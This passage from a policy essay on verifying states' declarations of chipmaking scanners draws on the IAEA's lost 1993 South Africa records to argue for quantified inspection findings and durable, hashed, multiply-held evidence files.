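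These findings don't include the size of the omission that inspectors could have detected, so a reader can't tell from "no evidence" whether the team would have noticed one bomb's worth of missing uranium or only ten. A finding on chipmaking tools could read as follows: "Inspectors compared the declaration with the records of three scanner makers and counted the scanners at all 60 declared sites. They estimate that these checks had a 90 percent chance of revealing an omission of three or more immersion scanners, and they found no omissions. Two serial numbers remain unexplained. The checks would probably not have revealed a scanner assembled from used parts." Writing the finding this way lets governments dispute each claim. If the agreement had defined a significant gap as one scanner, they could also see that the inspection had not met that standard.

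Inspectors should avoid calling a declaration "complete". They cannot know that it is, and finding one forgotten machine in a warehouse would discredit an otherwise sound report.

### Keeping the baseline file

Later inspectors can question or reuse a finding only if they still have the evidence behind it. The IAEA has lost most of its evidence from the 1993 visits to South Africa, and Kelley traces the loss to the agency's decision to keep everything in one department. The UN's Special Commission and the US government had largely directed the inspections in Iraq from outside, and the IAEA was determined to run the South African visits alone. Ambassadors in Vienna offered team members dinners to encourage them to share their findings, but the team handed all its records to its leader. When Kelley sent a short progress note to the American ambassador, her mission returned it and told him not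 to write about the subject.

South Africa's copies are gone as well. The IAEA team recommended keeping the programme's archive for three months in case of further questions and then destroying it, so that nobody could use it to build bombs. According to PNNL's interviews, the team then loaded the papers onto trucks, drove them into the desert and burned them. There was good reason to burn bomb designs, but because the IAEA's files are also lost, neither side can now repeat the check. Kelley had to reconstruct much of the story from memory.

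A list of chipmaking tools contains trade secrets but no bomb designs, so there is no comparable reason to destroy it. The file should hold the original declaration and every amendment, the sellers' lists, photographs of each scanner's frame and number plates, and the methods and assumptions behind each estimate. It should also record how inspectors resolved each discrepancy and what evidence they relied on.

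The declaring state and a third party should each hold a copy of the file, in addition to the inspectorate's own sealed copies. To guard against tampering, all of them could keep a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single serial number would change the code, but the code reveals nothing about the tools, so the inspectorate could publish it. The agreement should name an official responsible for the file and require someone to open and read a copy every few years to check that current machines can still read it. No one person should be able to authorise the destruction of any copy while a listed machine could still make chips.
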